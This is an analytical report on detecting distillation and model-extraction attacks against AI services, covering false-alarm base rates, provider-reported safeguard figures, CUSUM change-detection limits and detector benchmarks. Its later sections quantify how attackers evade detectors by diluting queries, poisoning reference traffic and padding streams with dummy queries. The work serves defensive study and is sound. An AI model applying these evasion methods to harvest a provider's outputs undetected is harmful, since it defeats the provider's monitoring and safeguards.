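| Accounts extracting | False-alarm rate 0.1% | 0.3% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% correct | 76% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 24% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 3% | 0.07% |

The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in February 2026 would be one in a thousand on a service with 24 million accounts. They would not all have been active at once, so the share at any one time would have been lower. The share also falls when a defence works and attackers give up or move to another provider. An unchanged detector then flags as many honest customers as before, and a smaller proportion of its alarms are correct.

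### Testing the same accounts every week

The calculation so far assumes one test per account, but an operator keeps testing. The next table shows the effect of repeated testing at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, assuming each honest account's results are independent from one test to the next. It also assumes that attackers stay active throughout, so repeated tests catch practically all of them.

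| Tests per account | Honest accounts flagged at least once | Correct share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 49% |
| 12 (monthly for a year) | about 11,900 | 8% |
| 52 (weekly) | about 50,600 | 2% |
| 365 (daily) | about 305,600 | 0.3% |

To keep the share of honest accounts flagged over a year at 0.1%, a weekly test could flag only about one in 52,000 each week. The limit would be less strict if the same customers were flagged repeatedly, as probably happened in PRADA's test.

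High-volume customers are tested most often. A company that sends 150,000 queries a year would fill 100 windows of Liu and colleagues' text detector. At that detector's false-alarm rate of 0.3% per window, the company would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the windows were independent.

Repeated testing can also help an operator if it acts only after a second alarm. If the two tests were independent, about 900 attackers and one honest customer would fail both. But if half of the honest customers who failed the first test also failed the second, for example because they run the same scripts each week, about 500 honest customers would fail both and only 64% of the double alarms would be correct.

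*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. In model extraction, however, the attacker continues to collect answers while the operator waits.

### Anthropic's figures from October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported a 90 to 99% fall in harvested data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. The figure therefore doesn't include the final answers they collected.

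Those answers still have some value for training a surrogate model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for a Chinese financial news site, reports Anthropic's own comparison. A surrogate trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The article doesn't give the surrogate's score before training, so it is unclear how much the summaries improved it.

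Anthropic also reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%. According to 许, this rate is for a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, such as requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. Anthropic runs the classifier on several commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and says the error rate is close to that of its safeguards against help with biological weapons.

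The classifier blocks individual requests, so the 0.1% rate is probably a share of honest requests, although the source doesn't give the unit or the traffic on which Anthropic measured it. If the rate is per request, a customer who sends 1,000 honest requests would have up to a 63% chance of at least one wrong block. If it is per account, it would affect only one honest customer in a thousand.

The base rate also depends on whether the detector judges accounts or requests. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and each distiller account sends 20 times as many requests as an honest one, all of them extraction attempts. Distillers then send about 2% of all requests. With 95% detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per request, 95% of blocks would be correct, compared with 49% of alarms in the account example. Even so, the operator could block a large share of its honest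 customers at least once.

A low error rate is also easier to achieve for this classifier than for the detectors in the research literature. Honest customers seldom have reason to ask a model to reproduce its hidden reasoning in another language, but they routinely ask ordinary mathematics questions. The 0.1% therefore can't serve as an estimate of the error rate for a detector of distillers who collect only ordinary answers.

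The classifier accounts for only part of the fall in harvested data. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit Claude's context history, which blocks one way of repeatedly trying to extract its reasoning. Some developers have had to update their software as a result. False-alarm rates don't include this extra work, because the restriction applies to every new account, not just those a detector flags.

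Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. One 2026 campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that rate an attacker would still collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours. The 0.1% figure applies to the classifier, not to bans, so the share of bans that affect honest customers could be higher or lower.

When the classifier blocks an honest customer's request, the customer gets no answer and may still be charged. Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests on 24 September 2026, but only if the safeguard that blocks them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that customers can be charged this way for legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits, so a customer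 whose normal work repeatedly resembles an attack could also have their usage limited.

Under the policy, 0.1% is a commercial threshold as well as a technical one. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is no higher than that, an operator would need about 3,000 independent honest requests with no wrong blocks. A large service can easily collect that many, but staff must first establish that the requests are honest, and the sample must include the unusual customers who are most likely to trigger the classifier.

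Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June announcement of hidden safeguards against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These shares are not error rates, because they include violators as well as honest users. They put a ceiling on the false-alarm rate but don't show how many of the affected organisations are violators.

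### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November 2026, covers both resistance to reasoning extraction and the detection of campaigns. It reports resistance as the success rate of attacks. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the average rate in OpenAI's internal tests as 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement, but a model that refused every request would score 0%. To judge the effect on honest users, readers would also need the share of ordinary requests that GPT-6.2 Astra wrongly refuses as extraction attempts.

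The tests also concern a particular kind of attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with the models so that the models reproduced protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. As with Anthropic's classifier, success against this method is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who asks normal questions and keeps the answers.

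For campaigns, the available figure is the number of bans. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI closes thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of accounts a week and removes whole networks at once. These counts include both correct and mistaken bans. If a service banned 10,000 accounts in a week, 100 would belong to honest customers if 99% of the bans were correct, and 5,000 if half were correct.

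An operator that closes whole networks of accounts may mistake a university class or an office for a distillation network and close every account in it. A false-alarm rate per network would count this as one error, even if 200 people lost access.

Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released information about distillation attacks on their services, and that Anthropic's report was the most detailed. In that report, Anthropic counted the accounts and exchanges it had judged to be involved in distillation attempts. Such counts depend on the operator's own judgments, so they can't show how often those judgments are wrong.

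### An unconfirmed accusation

On 24 November 2026, an anonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News asked how a company can prove that it isn't distilling Anthropic's models. According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), a German news report, the user wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The user said the company trains no models and suspected that its automated regression benchmarks, which run whenever it changes its AI settings, had triggered the accusation.

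The story is unconfirmed. The user didn't publish Anthropic's message or post again in the thread, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. The post could describe a false alarm, a correct accusation that the company denies, or something that never happened, so it isn't evidence about Anthropic's error rate.

The suspected cause is plausible, though, because a distiller's script could produce much the same traffic as a regression benchmark. In Khilar's work, coordinated benchmark users set off a detector about as often as distillation campaigns did.

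A company in this position would also struggle to prove its innocence. According to KIberblick, Anthropic's usage policy forbids using outputs to train a model without permission, and its commercial terms forbid building competing products or training competing models. Whether a customer has broken either rule depends largely on what it does with the answers. The company could show its benchmark code and the records of its test runs, but it can't easily prove that nobody trained a model on the stored answers. A 24-hour deadline would make a false alarm more harmful, because a company without these records ready might lose its access before it could assemble them.

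### How the response changes the tolerable rate

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what follows an alarm. Let G be the benefit of acting against one attacker and C the harm of acting against one honest customer, in the same units. Acting on every alarm does more good than harm if rβG is larger than (1 − r)αC, which gives a limit on the false-alarm rate:

$$\alpha<\beta\,\frac{r}{1-r}\,\frac{G}{C}$$

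With one attacker in a thousand accounts and 95% detection, the limit is about 0.095% when G and C are equal. The next table uses invented ratios to show how much the limit changes.

| Harm of one wrong action | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate | Correct alarms at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the benefit of one correct action | 0.95% | 9% |
| Equal to the benefit | 0.095% | 50% |
| Ten times the benefit | 0.0095% | 91% |

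A warning probably belongs near the top of the table. It takes up a few minutes of an honest customer's time, so an operator might accept that nine out of ten warnings go to the wrong people. However, a warning may also do little to stop an attacker, who can ignore it or move to another account. A lower G reduces the tolerable rate, just as a higher C does.

The number of alarms is the main limit on review by staff. Suppose the operator in the first example tests every account once a month and each review takes half an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the 1,949 alarms would require about six full-time reviewers. At 14%, the operator would need about 440.

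The service can also respond more strictly after a review. If reviewers correctly confirmed 90% of the flagged attackers and cleared 90% of the flagged honest customers, about 90% of the confirmed cases would be attackers, up from 49% of the flagged cases before review. When an honest job looks exactly like extraction, reviewers can't distinguish the two from the queries alone. They would need other evidence, such as payment details, the customer's identity or an explanation of what the job is for.

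Degraded answers can harm an honest customer for longer than a ban, even though the customer keeps access. The hidden safeguards that Willison describes weaken Fable 5's answers without the user's knowledge, whereas Anthropic's interventions against distillation attempts were visible. Honest customers who don't know that their answers are worse can't appeal, and may build products on those answers. The operator also doesn't receive the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. Hidden degradation therefore calls for a lower false-alarm rate than a visible block on one request, because a customer who sees the block can rephrase the request.

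A ban needs the lowest false-alarm rate, particularly if an attacker can quickly open another account but an honest business can't replace its history and integrations. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collected social-media reports of mass OpenAI bans in early November. Many of the reports concerned shared accounts or resold access, but some users said they had lost accounts that only they used. OpenAI had not confirmed or explained the bans.

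机器之心 also describes an earlier mistake that OpenAI did acknowledge. OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. Losing access for 11 days could harm someone with client work stored in the account far more than a blocked request would. A quick appeal would reduce C, and therefore the accuracy an operator needs before it bans anyone.

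## How delay, false alarms and dilution limit one another

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms against honest customers but gives attackers more time, because the evidence against an account takes longer to reach it. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s as the problem of quickest change detection, and have worked out the shortest average delay any detector can achieve at a given false-alarm rate. Their result also shows how much an attacker gains from dilution, the hiding of attack queries among ordinary ones.

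### Page's CUSUM and Lorden's limit

In quickest change detection, observations follow one distribution up to an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. For a query detector, the first distribution is benign traffic and the second is what the account sends once extraction has begun. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace the subject to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out that the control charts of that period judged each measurement on its own, which wastes the evidence in earlier measurements. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure, which keeps that evidence.

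CUSUM gives every query a score, the logarithm of how much more common that query is in the attack stream than in benign traffic. The score is positive for queries that are typical of the attack and negative for the rest. CUSUM adds up the scores and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero:

$$W_n=\max\left(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ln\frac{p_{\text{attack}}(x_n)}{p_{\text{benign}}(x_n)}\right)$$

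The detector raises an alarm when the total W reaches a threshold. Because of the reset, a long history of honest queries does not offset an account's later suspicious ones, whereas in PRADA it would hide part of the signal.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a simulated signal whose average rises at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect the rise sooner, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112.

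In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how short the delay can be. The letters G, D and r have new meanings from here on. G is the mean number of queries between false alarms on an honest account, so the false-alarm rate is 1/G per query. Lorden measured the delay by its average in the worst case, when the attack begins at the moment, and after the history, that suit the detector least. For large G, the shortest achievable delay is about:

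$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln G}{D}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attack stream from benign traffic. It equals the average CUSUM score of a query in the attack stream, so it measures how much evidence one such query adds on average. It is zero if the two streams have the same distribution. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the limit to calculate how quickly a monitor could detect that a language model has started to hallucinate. In its explanation of the limit, the detector must collect ln G units of evidence, and each observation adds D units.

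Suppose one in eleven honest queries is a mathematics problem, while the attacker sends nothing else. Each mathematics problem then scores ln 11, or about 2.4. With G at one million, the threshold is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, so six mathematics problems in a row set off the alarm. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by only 2.3, which delays the alarm by just one query when the attack is this obvious.

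One false alarm per million queries is a strict limit for a single customer, but a service handling a billion queries a month would still have about 1,000 false alarms a month.

### Why dilution works so well

Now suppose that only a share r of the account's queries serve extraction and the rest are ordinary. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities of query x in the attack and in benign traffic, and let u(x) = a(x)/b(x) − 1. Query x is then 1 + ru(x) times as common in the mixed stream as in benign traffic, so the divergence of the mixed stream is:

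$$D=\sum_x b(x)\,\bigl(1+r\,u(x)\bigr)\ln\bigl(1+r\,u(x)\bigr)$$

For small z, (1 + z) ln(1 + z) is approximately z + z²/2. Put ru(x) in place of z and sum over all queries. The first term vanishes, because a and b both add up to 1 and the benign average of u is therefore zero. The second term leaves:

$$D\approx\frac{r^2}{2}\sum_x b(x)\,u(x)^2=\frac{r^2X}{2},\qquad X=\sum_x\frac{\bigl(a(x)-b(x)\bigr)^2}{b(x)}$$

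X is the chi-squared divergence of attack queries from benign ones. It is large when the attack relies on queries that honest customers rarely send. In the mathematics example, X is exactly 10.

The attack fraction is squared because dilution leaves fewer attack queries in the stream and makes each one weaker evidence, since it could easily be one of the account's ordinary queries. At an attack fraction of 10%, mathematics problems make up about 18% of the stream, compared with 9% when there is no attack. Each one scores ln 2, or 0.69, instead of the 2.4 it would score without dilution, and every other query subtracts about 0.11.

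Putting this D into Lorden's formula gives the delay, and multiplying by r gives the number of attack queries answered before the alarm:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{2\ln G}{r^2X},\qquad \text{attack queries answered}\approx\frac{2\ln G}{rX}$$

If an attacker cuts the attack fraction to a tenth, the alarm therefore takes 100 times as long to sound, and the attacker collects ten times as many useful answers before it does. The table shows this for G = 1,000,000 and X = 10. Its last two columns use more accurate formulas.

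| Attack fraction | D | Delay, ln(G)/D | Attack queries in it | Delay, CUSUM formulas | Attack queries in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 276 | 28 | 196 | 20 |
| 5% | 0.0125 | 1,105 | 55 | 675 | 34 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 27,600 | 276 | 10,500 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 0.000005 | 2,760,000 | 2,760 | 243,000 | 243 |

The simple formula fails in the bottom row. It predicts a delay of 2.76 million queries, but a false alarm would stop the account after about a million. Lorden's result assumes that D stays fixed while G grows, and this assumption no longer fits when heavy dilution makes D so small.

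Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study attackers who choose a weaker signal the stricter the false-alarm limit is. They use exact formulas for CUSUM on a continuous signal, where h is the threshold:

$$G=\frac{e^{h}-h-1}{D},\qquad \text{delay}=\frac{e^{-h}+h-1}{D}$$

These formulas give the last two columns of the table. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that the formulas also become accurate for separate observations, such as queries, as the signal gets weaker. This result holds under conditions that the paper verifies for two standard families of distributions.

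The second approximation, r²X/2, overstates D and so underestimates the detection delay. In the mathematics example, at a 10% attack fraction, it gives 0.050 when the true D is 0.040, so the real delay would be about a quarter longer than estimated. At a 1% attack fraction, the error is only 3%.

Under the more accurate formulas, dilution helps the attacker only up to a point. The number of attack queries answered rises to about 240 at an attack fraction of 0.1%, but is only about 80 at 0.01%, because a false alarm stops the account before it has sent many attack queries. Ramtin and colleagues prove more generally that the most harm an attacker can do before the alarm, measured as signal strength times delay, grows with the square root of G. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore lets the most patient attacker collect about ten times as many answers, but gives the blatant attacker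 only two more.

The patient attacker sends about 240,000 ordinary queries to get those 240 answers. At a 1% attack fraction, the attacker would send about 100 ordinary queries for each useful one. An attacker may be able to afford this if they can resell the ordinary answers or already have customers whose traffic can serve as cover.

When the attacker halves the attack fraction from 10% to 5%, the detection delay rises from 196 to 675 queries. To bring it back to 196, the defender would have to accept far more false alarms, about one every 2,100 queries instead of one every million.

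### What the limit assumes

The calculation treats an account's queries as independent, but real queries seldom are. For example, a customer who asks one question about a tax form will probably ask another. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a later result by Tze Leung Lai that extends the limit to dependent observations, provided the evidence still builds up at a steady average rate. D must then measure only the evidence each query adds beyond what earlier queries provided.

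It also assumes that both distributions are known, including the attack fraction. A provider can estimate benign traffic from its logs but rarely has a sample of the next attack. Lorden also studied attacks that could be any member of a known family of distributions. The same limit applies, with D calculated for the actual attack, and the proposed test uses the member of the family that gives the strongest evidence of an attack in the data. A detector designed without assumptions about the attack, as most published ones are, should be slower than the table suggests.

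The analysis assumes that the attacker has one account, and this assumption matters most in practice. In the mathematics example, an account can send five undiluted attack queries without setting off an alarm. An attacker with 24,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic found in the three campaigns it described, could collect 120,000 answers that way. At an attack fraction of 1%, each account would collect about 105 answers before its alarm, for a total of around 2.5 million. A provider can respond by analyzing many accounts' queries together, but then honest customers' queries dilute the attack, and r falls without any effort by the attacker.

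### Diluted attacks in the June 2026 study

Liu and colleagues measured dilution directly in the June 2026 study that introduced the MMD-based text detector. They used fourteen pairs of attack and benign traffic from four families of attack. One family consists of medical questions, one puts SQuAD questions into a template, and the other two, MeaeQ and BERT-API, take their text from Wikipedia articles. For each pair and each of three random seeds, they built 50 windows of 1,500 queries at every attack fraction. A window with an attack fraction of 5% contains 75 attack queries and 1,425 benign ones.

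MMD was compared with six other detectors, all adapted to use the same sentence vectors and windows, with thresholds set on benign traffic alone. Four of the six are versions of PRADA, SEAT, DATE and Mahalanobis distance. CAP was designed to distort the answers to accounts whose queries cover too wide a range, but here it only measures that coverage. Pseudo-class energy sorts benign queries into clusters and scores how well a new query fits them. The table gives the average share of windows that each detector flagged.

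| Detector | Benign windows | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
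| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

MMD is clearly the best of the seven detectors, even though Mahalanobis distance caught more of the 5% attacks. If windows are independent, MMD's false-alarm rate of 0.3% per 1,500 queries means one false alarm per 500,000 queries, compared with one about every 10,600 for Mahalanobis distance. If one window in a thousand contained a 5% attack, about 16% of MMD's alarms would be correct, compared with 0.5% for Mahalanobis distance.

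The comparison is somewhat uneven. Averaging over 20 reference batches pushes MMD's false-alarm rate far below the intended 5%, while the other six detectors all exceed 5%. Some of those six fit a model to the same benign queries that set their threshold, which probably makes new benign queries look more unusual than they are. Part of MMD's advantage may therefore come from its calibration rather than from the quantity it measures.

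PRADA's average also hides a defect that an attacker could use. For one pair, with film reviews as the benign traffic and Wikipedia sentences as the attack, PRADA flagged 69% of windows when 25% of the queries were attacks, none at 50% and all at 100%. For this pair, an attacker would do better to send half attack queries than a quarter. A likely explanation is that a moderate number of attack queries pushes PRADA's score out of the normal range on one side and a large number pushes it out on the other, so the score looks normal somewhere in between.

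At a 5% attack fraction, MMD caught 59.0% of attack windows on average, but the rate varied widely between pairs. It caught every window from the template attack and fewer than one in twenty from two of the others. The eight BERT-API pairs combine the same four kinds of benign traffic with two kinds of attack text, so comparing them shows what makes an attack hard to catch.

| Benign traffic | Attack of random words, 5% fraction | Attack of Wikipedia sentences, 5% fraction |
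|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions) | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 90.7% | 4.0% |

Wikipedia sentences are closer than random words to what honest customers of these services send, so they have a smaller X in the derivation. People wrote SQuAD's questions from Wikipedia passages, while BoolQ's questions are real Google searches that were later paired with Wikipedia passages. For SQuAD and BoolQ, the detector flagged hardly more attack windows than benign ones.

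The average detection rate therefore gives a misleadingly short delay. If windows were independent, a detector that caught 59.0% of them would need about 2,500 queries on average to raise an alarm. At a detection rate of 4.0%, it would need 25 windows, or 37,500 queries. Averaging the delays for each pair gives about 8,200 queries, more than three times the first estimate.

For the pair of SQuAD questions and Wikipedia sentences, moderate dilution helps the attacker a great deal. At an attack fraction of 10%, MMD caught 60.7% of windows, which implies a delay of about 2,500 queries, 250 of them attack queries. At 5%, the attacker would get about 1,900 attack queries answered before the alarm. Halving the attack fraction multiplies the number of attack queries answered by more than seven, whereas the limit for an ideal detector implies a doubling at most. The main reason is probably that MMD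 discards all evidence at the end of a window. CUSUM would carry weak evidence forward from one window to the next.

### Longer windows and lower thresholds

MMD follows the same square law as the ideal detector. It compares average feature vectors, so if a share r of a window is attack queries, the window's average moves a share r of the way from the benign average to the attack average. The squared distance is then r² times that of a pure attack. The random variation between benign windows, which determines the threshold, shrinks in proportion to 1/W, where W is the window length. Detection should therefore depend mainly on Wr².

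Liu and colleagues tested several window lengths on five of the pairs. The results for the shortest and longest fit this rule.

| Window | Attack fraction | Wr² | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 queries | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 queries | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 queries | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

Four averages are weak support for a formula, but if it holds at lower attack fractions, detecting 1% attacks as often as 5% attacks would take windows of 37,500 queries, each containing 375 attack queries instead of 75. The provider would therefore answer five times as many of the attacker's useful queries before detecting the more diluted attack.

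For undiluted attacks, a long window delays detection with little or no gain in detection rate. Liu and colleagues report detection at or near 100% for attack fractions of 25% and above at every window length they tried. A window of 100 queries would therefore have caught almost every undiluted attack after 100 answers, while the standard window lets the attacker collect 1,500. With the shorter window, an attacker sending the 1,000 published reasoning questions might have been stopped after 100 of them, if those questions differ from the service's benign traffic as much as the tested attacks did.

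A provider could run short and long windows side by side, using the short one to catch blatant attacks and the long one to catch diluted ones. CUSUM does something similar automatically, since its total always covers the stretch of recent queries that looks most suspicious. With fixed windows, each added length brings its own false alarms. Liu and colleagues found false-alarm rates between 0% and 1.2% per window across the lengths tested. With windows of 100 queries, a rate of 1.2% would mean a false alarm about every 8,300 queries.

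Lowering the threshold helps less than lengthening the window. On the same five pairs, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile of the benign scores raised detection of 5% attacks from 74.4% to 83.6% and the false-alarm rate from 0.0% to 1.6%. If windows were independent, the average delay would fall from about 2,000 queries to 1,800, so the provider would answer about 11 fewer attack queries, but honest customers would face a false alarm about every 94,000 queries. The 1.6% rate is uncertain because the percentages are consistent with 250 benign windows per setting, in which case it represents only four false alarms.

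The choice of sentence encoder matters about as much as the threshold. Across five encoders, detection of 5% attacks over all fourteen pairs ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, and false alarms ranged from 0.3% to 1.7%. The encoder with the highest detection rate had a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, so the provider gets most of this improvement without many more false alarms. An encoder that separates attack queries from benign ones more sharply increases the distance that MMD measures, which changing the threshold cannot do.

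### Attack queries in the reference traffic

If a provider has missed earlier attacks, the past traffic that MMD uses as its reference will contain some attack queries. Liu and colleagues simulated this by adding attack queries to the reference traffic. They then recalculated the threshold and retested the detector on clean benign windows and on attacks.

| Attack queries in the reference | Benign windows flagged | 5% attack | 10% attack | All attack |
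|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

These numbers follow from the square law. If the reference contains a share c of attack queries and the window a share r, the squared distance between them is proportional to (r − c)². The distance therefore depends only on the size of the gap between the two shares, so a window with five percentage points fewer attack queries than the reference is as far from it as a window with five points more. In the four combinations with a five-point gap, the detector flagged between 57% and 63% of windows. When the shares were equal, it flagged about 1% or fewer.

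When 5% of the queries in the reference are attacks, the detector flags most honest windows and passes nearly all windows in which 5% of queries are attacks. An operator who monitored accounts one at a time would probably notice so many alarms. But an operator who monitored the service's combined traffic might not notice the problem, because new traffic could contain the same share of attack queries as the reference and so look normal.

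The 1% case is less dramatic but harder to notice. Detection of 5% attacks falls by almost half, but the false-alarm rate doesn't change, so a check on clean benign traffic would find nothing wrong. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues suggest starting from a trusted set of queries and controlling what enters it later. This conflicts with the need to refresh the reference as honest customers' habits change, since each update could add a slow attack's queries to what the detector treats as normal.

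### Attacks that blend in without dilution

Dilution lowers D by adding ordinary queries, but an attacker can also lower it by choosing attack queries that already resemble ordinary ones. The language-model benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes a test of this kind, although neither of its attacks is designed to evade detection. SeqKD draws its 1,000 queries from a pool in which 80% are real users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of chatbot conversations, and 20% are questions from eleven public datasets. QEDKS generates all but three of its 1,000 queries. Each attack gives 20 windows of 50 queries, and every window contains only attack queries.

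| Detector | SeqKD windows flagged (natural pool) | QEDKS windows flagged (generated) |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

MMD and SEAT detected the generated queries but not those from the natural pool. SEAT's single detection on the natural pool is what chance would produce, since its thresholds are meant to flag about 5% of benign windows. PRADA missed both attacks. The benchmark has only four held-out benign windows, too few to show how often these detectors would flag honest customers.

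MMD detected SeqKD in none of 20 windows. If the windows were independent, that result would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 14%. The expected delay would be about 360 queries at that rate, but 5,000 at a rate of 1%, which is five times the length of the attack.

Liu and colleagues don't name the source of the benign queries, and the SeqKD result depends heavily on it. If the benign queries came from a chat log like the one that supplies most of the attack's query pool, the two streams would have nearly the same distribution, and no detector that looks only at the queries could do much better than chance. The same attack should be easy to distinguish from the traffic of a service with a narrow purpose, such as a shop's help desk, so if the benign queries came from one, the detectors would have missed a detectable attack.

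The short windows may also be part of the reason. If the benign traffic was ordinary chat, only the 20% of queries that were dataset questions would be out of place, and the attack would behave like a diluted one with an attack fraction of 20%. With windows of 50 queries, Wr² would be 2, in the range where MMD missed many attacks in the June 2026 study. If the provider analyzed all 1,000 queries together, Wr² would be 40 and MMD might well detect the attack, but by then the attacker would have every answer.

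## Tests against attackers who know the detector

SeqKD's queries got past the detectors because they came from ordinary prompts, though nobody chose them to evade detection. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows how the detector works and changes the query stream to avoid an alarm. Tests of this kind usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a defence should still work when the enemy knows its design. Juuti and colleagues applied the principle strictly to PRADA by assuming that the attacker also knows the threshold, which a provider would try to keep secret.

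An adaptive test has to measure the additional queries that evasion costs, the detection rate that remains, and the quality of a surrogate trained on the altered stream. A low detection rate means little without the other two, because anyone can avoid alarms by sending only honest-looking queries and learning little from them. Suppose evasion takes e additional queries for each attack query, and the surrogate reaches quality q after B′(q) of the altered attack queries. The attacker's new budget is:

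$$B_{\text{adaptive}}(q)=(1+e)\,B'(q)$$

If e is 3 and the altered queries are less informative, so that the attacker needs twice as many, evasion multiplies the budget by eight. Measuring only e would give a factor of four. Attack queries make up 1/(1 + e) of the altered stream, which is one quarter in this example.

### Padding the stream with extra queries

Juuti and colleagues calculated how many dummy queries an attacker would need to hide an attack from PRADA, and the table shows the results. The dummy queries serve only to bring the distances back towards a bell curve. For T-RND on the traffic signs, the threshold was 0.94, the most sensitive setting.

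| Victim and attack | Attack queries | Additional queries | Additional per attack query | Attack fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 8.9 | 10% |
| Digits, T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Digits, Tramèr | 10,000 | 79,980 | 8.0 | 11% |
| Signs, Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 6.2 | 14% |
| Signs, T-RND | 6,680 | 19,986 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Signs, Color | 6,680 | 39,972 | 6.0 | 14% |
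| Signs, Tramèr | 10,000 | 99,990 | 10.0 | 9% |

Juuti and colleagues call these numbers a lower bound because they added suitable distances to PRADA's record without producing any images. An actual dummy image would have to fall in the right class and lie at the right distance from an image already on record. They tried several simple ways of making such images, but PRADA still raised an alarm. Images made from random noise, for example, formed a separate peak in the distances. Screening candidates before sending them worked for about 50 images, but after that they had to search through thousands of candidates to find one that passed.

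The bound holds only for attackers who use padding. T-RND's large step let it evade detection at PRADA's two lower thresholds on the traffic signs without any additional queries. That step also gave the highest targeted transferability of the attacks Juuti and colleagues ran on the signs, although they warn that changing the step size to evade PRADA may make the surrogate worse. Knockoff Nets, which PRADA was not designed to catch, doesn't need padding either.

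It is also hard to judge deterrence from a multiple of three to ten without knowing the price of a query. At an invented price of one dollar per thousand images, the padding in the table would cost about $5 to $100. But the attacks in the table are short. At the same ratio, the full T-RND attack of 102,400 queries on the digits would need about 305,000 dummy queries.

Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on FDINet, padding the attack queries with benign images. They raised the share of benign images in each 50-query block ten percentage points at a time until FDINet accepted the blocks. An attack of 50,000 queries needed between 75,025 and 240,634 additional queries, or 1.5 to 4.8 per attack query, depending on the attack and the victim.

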